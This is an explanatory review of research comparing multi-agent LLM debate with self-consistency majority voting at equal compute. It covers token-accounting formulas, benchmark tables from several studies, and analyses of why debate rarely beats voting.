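# Multi-LLM debate compared with self-consistency at equal compute

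## Debate, self-consistency and what equal compute means

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise, and settle on a final answer. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang et al., ICLR Blogposts 2025) tested five such methods on nine benchmarks and found that they rarely beat chain-of-thought prompting or self-consistency, which are simpler and need only one model.

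ICLR is a large annual machine-learning conference. The blogpost describes the result as surprising because a debate uses more computation than a single chain of thought, and more computation usually produces better answers. Whether a debate also uses more computation than self-consistency depends on how many answers go into the vote and on what is counted as computation.

### One debate, step by step

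The blogpost credits Yilun Du, Shuang Li, Antonio Torralba, Joshua Tenenbaum and Igor Mordatch with the first debate method for language models, which they introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They usually ran three agents, all copies of the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT, for two rounds. In each round, every agent gives one answer.

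In one arithmetic example from the conference version, by Du, Li and colleagues (2024), three agents have to compute 3 + 7×9 + 19 − 21×18, which equals −293. In the first round each agent sees only the question, and they answer 378 (just the last product, 21×18), −351 and −357. A program then pastes the other two agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, with the other opinions as "additional advice". In the second round two agents answer −293 and the third answers 19. The program returns the majority answer, −293, after six model calls, three in each round.

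A vote over the first three answers could not have returned −293, because no agent had given it. Du and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that debate does more than amplify a correct answer that some agent already had.

The second round of debate let each agent read the other agents' answers, but it also gave them another try. A model that gets a sum wrong will sometimes get it right on the next try without any new information. To measure the effect of reading the answers, we need to compare debate with giving the model the same number of tries and nothing to read, which is roughly what self-consistency does.

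### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model, in a single call, to write out its reasoning before it answers. On the same sum, the model might write that 7×9 is 63 and 21×18 is 378, that 3 + 63 + 19 makes 85, and that 85 − 378 is −293. Debating agents can reason this way too, so chain-of-thought is part of many debates as well as an alternative to them.

Self-consistency keeps the prompt but samples many complete solutions from one model, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. The model generates each solution without seeing the others. The method then ignores the reasoning and takes the most frequent final answer (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). If five samples on the sum end in −293, 378, −293, −351 and −293, the method returns −293.

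Self-consistency produced large gains for the models of the day. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Counting identical answers doesn't work for essays or code, because two essays never match word for word and two correct programs seldom do.

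Why should counting help at all? Take a question with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, independently on each sample. A majority of three is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A majority vote over three samples raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. Five samples raise it to 68.3% and nine to 73.3%. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

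Majority voting works better on questions with many possible answers. Wang and colleagues conjectured that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. If the 40% model never gives the same wrong answer twice, one correct sample out of three is enough for a three-way tie. With ties broken at random, the vote is right 49.6% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

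All of this assumes independent samples, and samples from one model are not fully independent. At the extreme, a model that misreads 40% of the questions in the same way every time and always gets the rest right would score 60% whether it is sampled once or a thousand times. For the cases in between, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for auditing comparisons of this kind, uses a standard formula for the effective number of samples, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine samples with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for votes, but it explains why the accuracy of self-consistency levels off as samples are added. Debate has the same problem when its agents are copies of one model, because their first answers are samples from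 that model.

### Four ways to count

If a vote improves with more samples, the size of the vote matters a great deal in any comparison with debate. "The same compute" has at least four meanings here:

- **Calls**: how many times the method runs the model.
- **Generated tokens**: how much text the model writes, in tokens, the word fragments that models process.
- **Total tokens**: what the model writes plus what it reads, counted over every call.
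- **Time**: how long the user waits for the final answer.

The first three rise together in a vote because every sample reads the same prompt and writes an answer of similar length. From the second round of a debate on, each agent also reads what the others wrote, so the three rise at different rates.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent samples cost as many total tokens as one debate. Let the prompt have c tokens and each answer ℓ tokens, so that one sample costs c + ℓ. A debate of K agents over T rounds makes KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ) before anyone reads anything. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 answers of ℓ tokens. Dividing the whole by the cost of one sample gives

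KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

and r is the answer's share of one sample's tokens.

With three agents, two rounds, a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, r is 0.75 and the formula gives 6 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.75 = 10.5. The debate makes six calls but uses as many total tokens as 10.5 samples.

| Measure | What the debate uses | Vote with the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6 | 6 samples |
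| Generated tokens | 1,800 | 6 samples |
| Total tokens | 4,200 | 10.5 samples |
| Time, if calls run in parallel | two answers, one after the other | any number of samples takes about half as long |

The formula assumes that each agent reads only the other agents' answers from the previous round. If every agent instead rereads all the answers from all earlier rounds, including its own, the same three-agent debate uses as much compute as 12.75 samples, and compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. Adding agents takes a lot of compute even under the formula's assumption: five agents over three rounds make 15 calls and use as much compute as 45 samples. Providers usually charge less for a token read than for a token written, and if the price ratio is one to five, the three-agent debate costs as much money as about 7.1 samples.

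Actual token counts vary because agents do not write answers of fixed length. Du and colleagues compared debates of three agents and two rounds with votes over six answers, so the number of calls was equal. On GSM8K, the debate generated 524 tokens per question and the vote 660. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the debate generated more, with 528 tokens to the vote's 422. When the task was to suggest a chess move, the debate generated about four times as many tokens as the vote. When the two methods perform similarly, the choice of measure can decide which comes out ahead, as it did in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment. Time is the least studied of the four measures, and none of the nine studies in that audit controlled it.

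No comparison can match all of these at once, but an unequal comparison is still useful if the inequality doesn't favor the method that the conclusion supports. To show that discussion helps, a study must find that debate beats a vote that had at least as much of the stated resource. A vote that had less can still show that discussion doesn't help, provided it does at least as well as debate.

### The first matched comparison

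Many papers on debate compared it mainly with a single answer from a single model. Debate adds both more answers and discussion, and taking a vote among more answers helps even without discussion.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the two in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They ran the 2023 debate prompts unchanged with three copies of an early GPT-3.5 model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and compared each debate with a vote over the same number of responses. They number rounds from the first exchange, so their "round 1" is the second round in this report.

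| Method | Responses per question | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7 |
| Self-consistency | 3 | 82.5 |
| Debate, two rounds | 6 | 83.2 |
| Self-consistency | 6 | 85.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 9 | 83.0 |
| Self-consistency | 9 | 88.2 |

With that many questions, the standard error on each figure is about one percentage point, so the 2.1-point gap at six responses could be due to chance, but the 5.2-point gap at nine is very unlikely to be. The third round of debate did not improve accuracy, while three more votes raised self-consistency's accuracy by almost three points. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses but did not report tokens. Since the debating agents read each other's answers and the voting samples did not, the vote very probably used fewer total tokens, so its lead is unlikely to come from extra compute.

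Du and colleagues, who ran the original study, got a different result. On GSM8K, using the same version of GPT-3.5, they report 85.0% for debate and 81.0% for a vote over six answers. They had only 100 questions, with standard errors of 3.5 and 3.9 points, so that result alone is weak evidence. But debate also led on two more sets of questions, by five points and then by eight. Averaged over the three sets, debate scored 83.3%, almost exactly what Huang and colleagues got, while the vote scored 77.7%, far below their 85.3%. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about the vote, which suggests a difference in how they sampled or counted the independent answers. Huang and colleagues reran only the word problems, so their replication does not test the original paper's other results, in which debate also led on arithmetic (81.8% against 75.0%), MMLU and chess.

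The conference version also reports that ten agents debating over two rounds scored 89.0% on GSM8K, while a vote over 50 answers scored 85.0%. The debate used fewer calls, 20 against 50, but probably more tokens in total. If each agent read the other nine responses in full, the debate used as many tokens as 20 + 90r samples, where r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. That is more than 50 whenever r is over a third, which is very likely on GSM8K, where the model's answers were about as long as the prompts. Because the vote probably used fewer tokens, its lower score cannot show that discussion was the better use of them. The standard errors are 3.1 and 3.6 points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

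Comparing debate only with a single answer can overstate how much the discussion helps. On the full test set, two rounds of debate raised the score from 76.7 to 83.2, a gain of 6.5 points. A vote over three independent answers, which a debate already has before the models read each other's work, gained 5.8 points. Using the remaining three calls for more independent answers would have added another 2.8 points, while using them for discussion added 0.7.

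## The 2025 evaluation of five debate methods on nine benchmarks

The ICLR blogpost covers five debate methods and nine benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues compared one method with a vote on one benchmark. It uses two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a companion paper, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the same tests with two more models, Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They later retitled it *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*.

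### Five ways to run a debate

Society of Minds, the method of Du and colleagues, ends in a majority vote. (The blogpost labels this method MAD, but also uses MAD to abbreviate multi-agent debate in general.) Exchange-of-Thought also ends in a majority vote, but it gives each agent a character trait, such as diligence or attention to detail, and attaches a confidence score to each answer so that the other agents know how far to trust it. ChatEval, which was built to evaluate texts, ends in a vote too. Its agents play different roles, and its versions differ in who responds when and whether a summary follows each round.

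The other two methods replace the vote with a judge. In Multi-Persona, an "angel" gives an answer, a "devil" opposes it, and a third agent decides. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits experts for the question, the experts draft a solution together, and a verifier can send them back to try again. On programming tasks, an extra stage runs the code and evaluates the result.

Five of the benchmarks test general knowledge (MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and AGIEval), two test mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH), and two test the ability to write short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). To save money, the team used at most 500 questions from each. It ran every method three times and compared the debate methods with three baselines: a direct answer, chain-of-thought with the instruction "Let's think step by step", and self-consistency.

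### The scores

The table gives a selection of the blogpost's average accuracies, in percent.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini: MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Llama 8B: MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 43.1 | 70.4 | 36.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 40.1 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – | 65.0 | 79.5 | 30.0 |
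| Society of Minds | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 53.4 | 63.9 | 40.2 |
| Multi-Persona | 75.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 10.3 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 94.4 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 26.6 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 93.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 81.1 | 39.8 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.4 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 13.3 |

Self-consistency has no score on the programming benchmarks because its majority vote does not work for programs. That leaves five debate methods on seven benchmarks, or 35 comparisons per model. Debate beat self-consistency in 3 of the 35 with GPT-4o-mini and 6 with Llama 8B.

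These few wins are weak evidence for debate. The three with GPT-4o-mini are all by two points or less, which is about one standard error on 500 questions. The six with Llama 8B all come from AGIEval, GSM8K and MATH, the only three benchmarks where self-consistency scored below a single chain of thought. On MATH it scored ten points below, and the blogpost does not include an explanation. A vote can do worse than a single sample when the model keeps making the same mistake, but a ten-point drop could also come from a fault in how the program extracted or matched the answers. In the companion paper, Zhang and colleagues report 42.25% for the same test instead of the blogpost's 30.04%, which would reduce debate's six wins to four.

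Some debate methods fell much further behind self-consistency than others. With GPT-4o-mini, ChatEval averaged 2.2 points below self-consistency over the seven benchmarks, Society of Minds 2.7 points below, and Multi-Persona 9.2 points below.

Llama 3.1 70B is a large exception. Debate beat self-consistency in 18 of 35 comparisons with this model but only 8 of 105 with the other three, for a total of 26 of 140.

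For chain-of-thought, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether variation between runs could explain the differences, and counted a tie when it could. Each method has 36 comparisons, one for each pair of model and benchmark.

| Method against chain-of-thought | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Multi-Persona | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 2 | 13 | 21 |
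| ChatEval | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| All five | 16 | 73 | 91 |

Debate won 9% of these comparisons and lost 51%. Three runs show how much a score varies when the same questions are repeated, but not how much it would vary with different questions, so some of the wins and losses might not recur on a new set. Still, every debate method lost more often than it won.

### Why Multi-Persona and AgentVerse did badly

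Multi-Persona requires the devil debater to oppose whatever the angel debater answers. When the angel is right, the devil has to argue for a wrong answer, and if the judge sides with the devil, the debate ends before the angel can reply. The blogpost attributes the method's low scores to this rule and notes that the damage is greater with a weak model such as Llama 8B.

AgentVerse requires answers in a strict format, and the debate fails when an agent departs from it. With Llama 8B it scored 13.3% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the score mostly measures whether the model can follow the format. AgentVerse did much better with GPT-4o-mini and had the best HumanEval score of any method, though that may be due to the stage that runs the code rather than the debate.

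Better settings might have made these methods more competitive. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found that several debate systems, including Multi-Persona, improved with tuning. Adjusting how readily the agents agreed could lift debate above every non-debate method they tested. Their benchmarks were medical, so the same settings may not carry over, though Multi-Persona can clearly do better than its default scores suggest. But when many designs are tried, the best can win by luck. In a simulation where no design was really better, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that picking the best of 20 while ignoring the compute spent on the search produced a false win 24.6% of the time.

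The researchers also counted how many wrong direct answers each method corrected and how many right ones it made wrong. The difference between the two counts gives the change in accuracy. Self-consistency corrected many answers and made few wrong. Multi-Persona and AgentVerse sometimes corrected about as many, but they made more wrong. The researchers conclude that debating agents overturn answers too readily and cannot reliably identify the wrong ones.

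These counts cannot show that reading another agent's answer caused an agent to change its own. Self-consistency uses step-by-step prompts and the direct answer does not, so some of self-consistency's corrections come from the prompt. Two direct answers to the same question would also sometimes differ, because the models sample with some randomness.

### Was the compute equal?

Zhang and colleagues adjusted the number of rounds so that each debate made about six model calls, the same number as the usual design of three agents and two rounds. This makes the five debate methods roughly comparable with one another, but neither the blogpost nor the February 2025 version of the paper gives the number of samples behind the self-consistency scores in the main tables. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the study as matching neither tokens nor cost.

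The number of self-consistency samples, which is not reported, affects what the comparison shows. With three agents and two rounds, Society of Minds uses as many total tokens as 6 + 6r samples, which is between 6 and 12. If self-consistency used six samples or fewer, it had no more calls or tokens than debate, and its higher scores show that debate used its compute less effectively. If it used 20, its larger budget might explain its lead.

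The comparison with chain-of-thought is safer in this respect because chain-of-thought makes one call and a debate makes about six. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked all 180 combinations of method, model and benchmark and found that in 131 of them debate failed to beat a baseline that used no more compute. The other 49 remain undecided because none had a baseline with a verified budget at least as large as debate's.

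The team raised the budgets of debate and self-consistency together only in its scaling tests. It ran debates with three, six and nine agents, giving self-consistency a correspondingly larger budget, and debates with two, three and four rounds. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably raise accuracy. Exchange-of-Thought improved somewhat but still did worse than the other debate methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, debate falls furthest behind when self-consistency has a comparable number of calls or tokens. The scaling tests are the study's most direct evidence on equal compute, but they used only three of the nine benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval), and self-consistency cannot run on HumanEval.

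The blogpost also plots accuracy against generated tokens. Only Exchange-of-Thought (on GSM8K and MMLU) and Society of Minds (on HumanEval) became more accurate as they generated more tokens, and neither was the best method on those benchmarks. But across all methods, including self-consistency, those that generated more text tended to be more accurate. Generated tokens leave out everything the agents read, so this measure understates how much compute debate uses.

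### Prompts and inconsistencies

Chain-of-thought also has a prompting advantage, because the team kept each debate method's original prompts and some of them do not ask for step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with direct answers and 80.7% with chain-of-thought. Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought scored between the two, so they may have trailed chain-of-thought more because of their prompts than because of the debate itself.

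The mathematics scores are consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought improves on a direct answer by only 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH, presumably because the model writes out its working even without being told to. Society of Minds beat chain-of-thought on both benchmarks and finished within 1.5 points of self-consistency, behind on one and ahead on the other. Across all four models, Society of Minds lost to chain-of-thought in 10 of 20 comparisons on general knowledge but only two of eight in mathematics.

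With Llama 8B, however, Society of Minds scored 63.9% on GSM8K, below even a direct answer, so the missing step-by-step instruction cannot fully explain the low score. The main tables use the original prompts, and only a test in the paper's appendix adds the instruction to the debates.

Chain-of-thought is sometimes a weak baseline. On HumanEval, Llama 8B scored 54.1% when answering directly and 37.6% with chain-of-thought. Three debate methods scored higher than chain-of-thought but lower than direct answering.

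The blogpost answers some of these objections. The team changed only the number of agents, the number of rounds and the models, because most debate methods let users adjust these and larger tests would have cost too much. It did not search for better prompts, but it made sure that the main ideas of each method were in use, such as the confidence scores in Exchange-of-Thought and the hiring stage in AgentVerse. The team calls the result a "qualitative reproduction". This standard is reasonable for testing whether these methods work as published, but it leaves open how well debate could work with better prompts.

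Zhang and colleagues also deny that their results contradict earlier findings. Most of the original papers had not compared debate with chain-of-thought on these benchmarks, and debate did usually beat a direct answer. They count 34 such wins in 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini. The averages in their table show 32 wins and a tie, which supports the same conclusion.

Two other inconsistencies affect how Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought compare with chain-of-thought. Zhang and colleagues write that Society of Minds does worse than chain-of-thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in their table it scores higher on GSM8K and MATH and ties on MMLU-Pro. Exchange-of-Thought's GSM8K score with the same model is 94.4% in the blogpost and 91.4% in the paper. Chain-of-thought scored 93.6%, so Exchange-of-Thought beats it only by the blogpost's figure. Neither inconsistency changes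 the count of 3 wins in 35 over self-consistency.

### Mixing models

The most promising results in the study come from debates between different models. The team combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku in groups of three. The blogpost doesn't name the debate method, but the scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini are very close to those of Society of Minds in the main table.

| Agents | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
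|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 94.8 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Three Llama | 84.0 | 69.5 | 84.2 |
| Three Claude | 87.8 | 64.0 | 55.1 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 95.0 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 94.4 | 76.8 | 88.2 |
| One Claude, two Llama | 90.5 | 64.6 | 70.0 |

Across the seven possible mixtures and three benchmarks, the mixture beat the best team made of copies of one of its members in 9 of 21 cases, five of them on HumanEval. On that benchmark, both mixtures of GPT and Llama scored more than seven points higher than three Llamas and more than eight points higher than three GPTs. On MMLU, one GPT and two Llamas beat three Llamas by four points, but replacing one of three Llamas with Claude lowered the score by 14 points.

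Zhang and colleagues developed the idea into Heter-MAD, an addition that works with any of the five methods. Each time an agent responds, it picks a model at random from a pool. They report that this improved all five methods. However, their main table compares the mixed debates with the average score of debates that each use a single model, which is easy to beat. Two GPTs and one Llama scored 79.0% on MMLU, above the weighted average of 78.1% for the two single-model teams but below the 84.2% scored by three copies of Llama.

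Different models also tend to make different mistakes, which makes a vote more accurate even when no model reads another's answer. We would have to compare a debate between different models with a vote over independent answers from the same mix of models to find out whether the discussion helps. The main table doesn't include this comparison, but later studies do.

### What the team suggests

In the blogpost, the team suspects that the benchmarks partly explain the result, since most of their questions need only one piece of knowledge. If an agent either knows the fact or doesn't, the agents have little to discuss, and debate becomes an inefficient way to draw more samples. The team does not see the result as a reason to give up on debate and would rather test it on problems that require several pieces of knowledge.

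The team also thinks the agents should compare their reasoning step by step. In the current methods, they exchange whole responses and react mainly to differences in their final answers, without looking for the step where their solutions diverge. Finally, all five methods use models that were not trained to debate and that may favor certain answers whether or not they are correct. The team suggests teaching them to debate, either with examples in the prompt or with further training.

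## What debate adds to a vote when budgets are matched

Comparing a vote over the agents' first answers with a vote over their answers after debate can isolate the effect of exchanging answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of one model on seven benchmarks.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vote over first answers averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate variants averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The variants differed in which agents read which answers and in the number of rounds (two, three or five). Extra compute cannot explain the vote's lead, because the vote uses only the five answers that a debate starts from.

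The Qwen average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate variant with the best average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that variant averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without the arithmetic questions. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a debate with one exchange scored within a point of each other on all four benchmarks.

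Choi and colleagues also found a likely reason why earlier studies disagreed about the vote. They scored the same kind of GSM8K experiment with two answer-extraction programs. With their own program, which relies on a fixed answer format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the program from the original debate study, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. A faulty extractor can therefore change which method scores higher. This may be why Du and colleagues got a much lower score for the vote than Huang and colleagues did, but the test used a different model, so it can't confirm this explanation.

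### A model of agents that count

Choi and colleagues propose a model of why reading other agents' answers would not help. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and it gives the answer with that probability. When it reads other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer.

Take an agent with counts of 2, 1 and 1, where the 2 belongs to the right answer. Its belief in the right answer is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose it reads two answers from agents with the same belief, so each answer is right half the time:

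- Both are right with probability 1/4, and its belief rises to 4/6.
- One is right with probability 1/2, and its belief stays at 3/6.
- Neither is right with probability 1/4, and its belief falls to 2/6.

The expected belief is 1/4 × 4/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 + 1/4 × 2/6 = 0.5, the same as before. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the average belief of the agents it reads equals its own. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. Individual debates drift towards or away from the right answer, but these drifts average to zero.

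The proof assumes that agents respond to how many peers hold an answer and ignore how good the arguments are. If a right answer instead came with a more convincing argument and added two to its count, while a wrong answer still added one, the expected belief in the example would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56. The theorem therefore shows only that debate cannot raise the average agent's accuracy if arguments have no influence beyond the answers attached to them. Whether they have such influence is an empirical question.

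Choi and colleagues' data fit the model only partly. They describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, which is true on several benchmarks. But the Qwen agents got worse in every round on Formal Logic, a 126-question part of MMLU, falling from 49.4% to 40.5%. On GSM8K they fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. In a more direct test on Formal Logic, the researchers reran single rounds of a sparser debate five times each and found changes of about two points or less, much closer to the model's prediction.

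The series may also leave out the largest drop. Single Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, but the debate series starts at 54.0% in round 1. Choi and colleagues number the independent answers as round 0, so round 1 presumably comes after the first exchange. An agent that copied the most common first answer would have scored 99%, so the agents seem to have done worse than if they had simply counted their peers' answers.

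Two changes to the procedure support this reading. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. A third version, which stopped agents from changing their answer once it was right, scored about 83%. It can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, but it shows that agents often reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it.

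### Nine answers with and without an exchange

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote that used fewer calls. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave both methods the same number of calls. They tested 23 small open models, most with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compared three-agent debates over three rounds with votes over nine independent samples.

| Accuracy (%), mean of 23 models | Single answer | Debate, 9 answers | Vote, 9 samples |
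|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate and the vote each beat a single answer by four points on average. The only difference between the two that chance does not easily explain is the vote's lead on CommonsenseQA. The methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total, close to what the token formula gives when agents reread the whole transcript, and took 1.6 times as long to run. Since debate had at least as much of every measured resource, the result is good evidence that the exchange between agents was not worth the extra tokens and time on these tasks.

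In ten teams of mixed models, a vote over the three first answers averaged 84.6%, and one exchange raised that average to 87.2%. Further rounds left the score between 87.0% and 87.5%. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%.

That is better than the martingale model predicts, but persuasive arguments aren't needed to explain it. If most first answers to a question are right, agents that copy the majority will improve individually, but copying can't make the group more accurate than the first vote. The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, so some of the gain must have another source. It may be the extra attempts, which helped just as much when they were used for independent samples.

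Ferreira and colleagues also compared debate among different models with a vote over the same models, which the Heter-MAD results had not done. Across 80 teams of three, debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, it scored 0.93 points lower. Mixing models helped a great deal, but voting was enough to get the benefit. When a mixed debate beat its best member's solo score by at least ten points, the average gain was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote.

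There were exceptions where debate did better than a vote. Teams made up entirely of strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate. Teams of four different models, with the weakest model included twice, scored 2.8 points higher with debate on MMLU. The interval for that 2.8-point gain excludes zero, but it is one of 20 combinations of team type and benchmark, and the same teams scored 1.25 points lower with debate on GSM8K. The result for strong teams deserves a follow-up, because a study of small models cannot show whether the advantage grows with ability.

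To test free text, where voting is impossible, the researchers had models write biographies of computer scientists and checked the claims against reference articles. Among claims that the articles could confirm or contradict, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 64.6% in a pool of nine independent biographies. Part of that lead comes from pooling more text per scientist, so this result is weaker evidence than the scores on questions with fixed answers.

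### Transcripts that leave no room to answer

In Ferreira and colleagues' first results, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points across all team sizes. The cause was partly technical. For five models that write long chains of thought, the transcripts filled the context window, which is the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. In later rounds these models returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. When the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

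A second setting had the opposite effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate at first scored 3.2 points higher than the vote. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and many independent samples ran out before reaching an answer. Debating agents were affected less because in later rounds they could start from their peers' conclusions. With the intended limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. Each of these settings had produced a larger apparent difference than the one that remained after correction.

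Even when a transcript fits, reading it can take up space that an agent needs for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) made reading and reasoning share one fixed window. Each voter could use all the space left after the question, whereas a debating agent gave up part of it to its peers' messages. The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size, and a paired test found debate significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with tight windows and nearly disappeared with a loose one. This setup explains how debate can lose when space is short, but it provides little evidence about debates in which every agent has room to spare.

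### A result in favor of debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that debate scored higher than voting. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%. The best vote used ten samples and scored 68.7%, while the best debate used four agents and two rounds and scored 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which models repeatedly read a set of answers and write improved ones before a final model combines them, scored 71.4%.

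The experiment matched the methods approximately on estimated running time. A model can process a whole prompt at once but must generate its answer token by token, so reading takes less time per token than writing. The paper's formulas and hardware figures imply that the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. The best debate therefore takes about as much time as nine samples. If answers are three times as long as the question, it uses about as many total tokens as 17 samples. But the vote stopped improving at around ten samples, so a larger token budget would probably not have closed the gap.

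A more serious worry is that the lead of 1.3 points could be due to chance. It amounts to 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way. Both methods answered the same questions, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than those intervals suggest, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report one. The lead would be significant at the 5% level only if there were no more than about 44 questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. That would be very close agreement for methods that each got about 300 wrong.

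The 70.0% is also the best of several debate scores, selected on the same questions used to report the results. The researchers tried 34 configurations across all methods. Debate had two settings to vary, agents and rounds, while the vote had only the number of samples, so debate had more chances to score high by luck.

Ferreira and colleagues found that the vote scored two points higher than debate on MMLU-Pro, averaged over their 23 models. However, one of those models scored 78% alone and only 53% in debate, which looks like another overflowing transcript. The positive result may still hold for larger models, but it comes from a single family of models that were not trained for long reasoning, and the researchers leave reasoning models to future work.

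### The same tokens, and messages about other questions

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine papers on multi-agent systems, and this study was the only one in which such systems beat a vote or another matched baseline on average. In the other eight, the multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below such baselines and failed to beat them in 74% of 474 comparisons. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the systems were compared with repeated samples instead. Most of those 53 gains were small enough to be noise.

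The average covers only these nine papers and does not represent the whole field. Six of them are skeptical audits, so we would expect a negative result from this selection. The audit also covers systems other than debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore ran his own experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 total tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The vote's estimated advantage is 1.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 6.5-point advantage for the vote to a 3.5-point advantage for debate. The result is therefore consistent with an advantage for debate as small as the one Wunderlich and colleagues report. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse than the vote here, by 7.2 points, although it had been the best method with the 70B model.

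The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which each agent received messages about a different question, cut or repeated to the length of the real ones. This debate scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real one. If the arguments had contributed much to the score, replacing them with irrelevant text should have lowered it more, though with 250 questions a modest effect could go unnoticed.

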